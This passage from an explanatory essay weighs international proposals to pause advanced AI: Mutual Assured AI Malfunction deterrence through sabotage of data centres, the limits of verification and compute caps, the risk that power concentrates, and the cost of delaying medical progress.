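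Countries outside the coalition may not accept its authority. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that one bloc can't govern such large risks alone. It proposes a United Nations process to design verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Sinha pointed out that every measure meant to slow China would also slow countries such as India.

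In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI capable of dominating them, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it knew this. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed to some extent. To make it more stable, they advised governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

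This kind of deterrence answers premise 4 of the objection without a signed agreement, because fear of attack restrains the rival. It would also provide a penalty where Gan's fails, since a country too frightened of a race to restart its own programme might still be willing to damage its rival's.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several respects, however. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible, so a state would have to guess when to strike. If it waits too long, the rival may already have copied the model elsewhere or begun to use it for defence. If it strikes early, it may start a war over a project that posed no threat. The state under attack might retaliate for the loss of a data centre, particularly if the same site served its army.

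Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect miscalculation. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. They add that fear of a disarming first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. A covert cyberattack could make this worse, because a government that discovers one can't be sure whether the attacker wanted to delay a training run or prepare for an invasion.

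Threats of sabotage can also undermine inspection. A government that declares its data centres gives its rival a list of targets, so it has a reason to hide them, scatter them or put them underground. Inspectors then know less, and the rival has more cause for suspicion. MIRI's draft combines declarations with a right to sabotage, so members would have to be convinced that only violators would be targeted.

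### What an agreement might cost

An organisation able to inspect every large computer and forbid certain research would have great power, and so would the governments that controlled it. If development continued only at a few approved sites, their operators might have no competitors. An authoritarian government could also use the monitoring to watch its own citizens. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating any regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

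A race could concentrate power even more than an agreement would, if the winner gained the military advantage that governments expect. Which would concentrate power more depends on how likely such a victory is and whether the inspectors' powers can stay narrow. Rules that apply only to very large clusters would not affect ordinary users, but the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft would affect many university laboratories and small firms, and its ban on research would affect people who own no special hardware.

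Halting AI could also delay cures. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many millions of people could die because of a decade-long halt. But the same halt could save far more lives if advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, so the strength of this objection depends on the size of the danger.

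The proposals differ greatly in what they would give up. In Plan A's scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. At its present growth rate of about 3 per cent, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double. MIRI's treaty would preserve today's AI but give up most of the progress that Plan A allows before 2035.

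Both proposals face the objection that limits on computing power will become less effective over time. Finke notes that a cap on training is not a pause, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. MIRI's lower estimate is that efficiency improves 16-fold a year. After one year of progress at that rate, a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would produce a model almost as capable as GPT-4. After two years, it would produce a model that would take more than ten times GPT-4's computation to train with today's methods. Progress would probably slow once the largest laboratories stopped experimenting, but members would still have to keep lowering the cap or stop research into more efficient methods.

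Verifying that research has stopped is much harder than counting chips, because a mathematician can work out a better training method on paper, and a file containing it can cross a border unnoticed. Hardware also changes, and Plan A assumes it would take about ten years before someone could build enough computing power that inspectors couldn't track. That period ends in 2039 if counted from an agreement in 2029, a year before the planned restart.
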